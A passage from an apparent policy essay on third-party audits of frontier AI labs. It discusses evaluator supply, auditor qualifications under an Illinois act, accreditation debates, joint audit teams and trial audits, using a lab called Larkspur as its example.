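A shortage of evaluators may not be the main problem. Apollo Research is sending six staff to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. If a dozen labs each needed an audit of that size every year, the audits would take 24 person-years annually. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time evaluators, far more than this would require, though many work for governments and the rest are already busy with the labs' own agreements and the EU's requirements. Deeper audits at the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues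 propose would also take much more than two person-years each.

Finding the right mix of skills is harder. An Illinois auditor needs to sample records and write an opinion that will stand up in court, which is routine work for accountants, but it also has to understand what the virus evaluation measures, and hardly any accountants do. The act requires an auditor to have "experience employing or contracting with" people who know about the safety of frontier models. If this is read literally, a firm could qualify by having hired such people for an earlier job, even if none of them worked on Larkspur's audit. The list of names in the report would reveal this unless Larkspur redacted it.

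Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord doesn't define who can be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

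Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and has certified Anthropic, one of the six signatories. Rules built around accreditation would suit Schellman better than METR, which has no accreditation. Desai concedes, against the firm's interest, that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The article also warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers. This is a fair concern for the wider market but hardly applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

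Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology have less to gain, since neither organisation sells audits, though the Center gets some of its funding from technology companies. In *Going pro?*, a paper for the two organisations, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen found that people in the field disagreed about how much standards help. This is a reason not to set professional standards for frontier auditors too soon. A licensing exam in 2027 would probably test management systems, data protection and bias, because knowledge of those subjects is the most settled. It could keep out a virologist who knows how to break Larkspur's safeguards and let in a firm that has never tried to break them.

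A joint team would avoid this problem. An accounting or certification firm could check the records and sign the report, while a specialist evaluator reran the virus evaluation and judged the threshold. The Illinois act permits this by letting the auditor contract with experts. The evaluator's findings would then go into a report that the lab has to publish in part, which is better than the publication terms most evaluators can negotiate. But the firm signing the report, which hopes Larkspur will hire it again, would decide which findings to include.

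Labs could try such teams before they have to. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, so that a developer can find and fix problems early. A trial would also train auditors who have never worked inside a frontier lab. Larkspur wouldn't have to publish the result, so it could let the auditors comment on the 60% threshold and change the threshold before the first official audit. However, it could also use trials to find the firm that asks the fewest questions and hire that firm for the official audit.
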